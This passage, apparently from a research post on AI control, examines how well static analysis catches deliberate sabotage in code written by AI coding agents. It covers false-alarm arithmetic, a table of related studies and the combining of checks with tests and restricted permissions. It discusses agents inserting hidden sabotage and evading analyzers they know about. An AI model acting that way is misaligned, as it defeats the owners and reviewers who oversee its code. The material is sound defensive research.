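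Evident was tested on 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. Depending on the language model, it removed between 49% and 64% of the false alarms and none of the real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, it removed more false alarms but also dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. Its overall accuracy was still slightly higher than Evident's, so accuracy is a poor measure when missing a bug is worse than doing an unnecessary review.

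None of the 40 bugs was missed, but the true miss rate could still be several percent. Eva's result is sound for the set-up program, but the automatic checks don't prove that this program covers everything the real driver can do. The bugs were also accidental, and the models had no reason to hide them. To guard against sabotage, the agent that wrote the code should not also write the set-up program, for the same reason it should not write Eva's stubs.

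### The missing trial

No one appears to have published a trial of a sound analyzer on sabotage written by an AI. The nearest studies each lack at least one part of it:

| Study | Who wrote the flawed or harmful code | Deliberate? | Sound tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ji and colleagues | Researchers | Yes | No |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Mostly researchers, apparently with AI help | Yes | No |
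| Truong-Le and colleagues | Contributors to public collections | Yes | No |
| Improta | Researchers | Yes | No |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | AI agents | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | AI agents | No | No, attacks on the running program |
| *The Prover Is the Judge* | AI agents | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly contest organizers | Yes, as test cases | No |
| Li and colleagues | Driver developers | No | Yes, for part of the process |

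There seems to be little research on static analysis of code written by AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers by topic and put only one in this category.

The DARPA trial with 57 Trojans would be a good model for the missing experiment. An AI agent would replace the hired companies, and the defenders would choose the properties to check before seeing any code. The trial would also need many changes that the same agent made without sabotage, to measure false alarms. Without such an experiment, an owner can rely on what a sound tool guarantees about a stated property, but can't know what share of an agent's sabotage would violate such a property.

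### How many alarms would be real?

Sabotage is presumably rare, and this makes even a fairly accurate tool expensive to use. Suppose that agents submit 10,000 changes and 10 of them contain sabotage. Suppose also that a tool catches 82% of the sabotaged changes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Then, on average:

- sabotaged changes flagged: 10 × 0.82 = 8.2
- honest changes flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5
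- total: about 508 alarms, of which about 8 are real

Only one alarm in 62 is real, and the tool misses about two sabotaged changes. At half an hour per alarm, a reviewer needs 254 hours, or more than six working weeks, to check all 508. After dozens of false alarms in a row, the reviewer may well dismiss a real one.

All these rates are assumptions. The 82% is the published figure for IFT in the DARPA trial, and a different tool or attacker would give a different number. The 5% is close to what SkillsMetric's results imply, about 96 of its 2,000 ordinary skills, but nobody has measured it for changes by coding agents. Nobody knows how often agents commit sabotage either. It is therefore more useful to see how the answer changes with the assumptions:

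| Assumption changed | Alarms | Real ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 508 | 8 |
| The tool catches all sabotage | 510 | 10 |
| It flags 1% of honest changes | 108 | 8 |
| It flags 0.1% of honest changes | 18 | 8 |
| 100 changes contain sabotage | 577 | 82 |

Reducing false alarms saves far more work than improving detection does. Improta's results show the effect of the last row in practice. When the share of poisoned samples rose from 5% to 20%, Semgrep's detection rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but the share of its alarms that were real rose from 30% to 80%, mostly because more samples were poisoned. At the other extreme, Chen, Ji and colleagues ran SkillsMetric on the instruction files of 138,133 published skills. It flagged 2,414, and the highest-scoring ones were mainly legitimate security tools.

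The calculation is too pessimistic about alarms on honest changes, because some will point to accidental flaws that the owner wants to fix anyway. It also uses an average detection rate, which may be too optimistic for an author who knows the tool.

With a sound analyzer, the owner can have the agent do most of the work of handling false alarms by rejecting every change that raises an alarm until the agent rewrites it. The reviewer can then spend time on the properties being checked and any exceptions the agent requests.

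### Static analysis as one check among several

AI control is oversight designed to work even if the model is hostile. Static analysis can be one part of it, alongside tests, independent review and restricted permissions.

These checks catch different things. GNATprove ruled out run-time errors in the SSH code on every possible run, which no test could do, but it missed the swapped values, which a test against OpenSSH revealed. An independent reviewer can ask whether a change has a legitimate reason to read a password file, even if no property covers it.

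Static analysis and tests probably tend to miss the same sabotage, because people who don't think to forbid a harm often don't think to test for it either. So if each misses 20% of sabotage, together they probably miss more than the 4% given by multiplying their failure rates, which assumes that their misses are unrelated. Restricted permissions are valuable for this reason, since they limit the damage even if nobody recognizes the sabotage. For example, an agent that has no access to the release system can't alter a release, whatever its code contains.
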